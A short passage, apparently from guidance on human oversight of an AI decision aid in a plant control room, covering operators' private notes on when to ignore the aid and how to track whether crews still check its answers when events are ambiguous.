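| Operators keep private notes on when to ignore the AI | They know about a weakness that the display does not show | Investigate it and correct the display or the AI |

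Less checking is not always a bad sign, because opening the trend may add little when the aid lists one event and the radiation reading is already on the same screen. The plant should record separately how often crews check when the aid lists two events or when a reading contradicts its answer. If checking in those cases falls from 90% to 60% (illustrative figures), the display no longer makes crews doubt the answers they should doubt, and the plant should withdraw the aid's advice until a simulator test shows that a revised display works.
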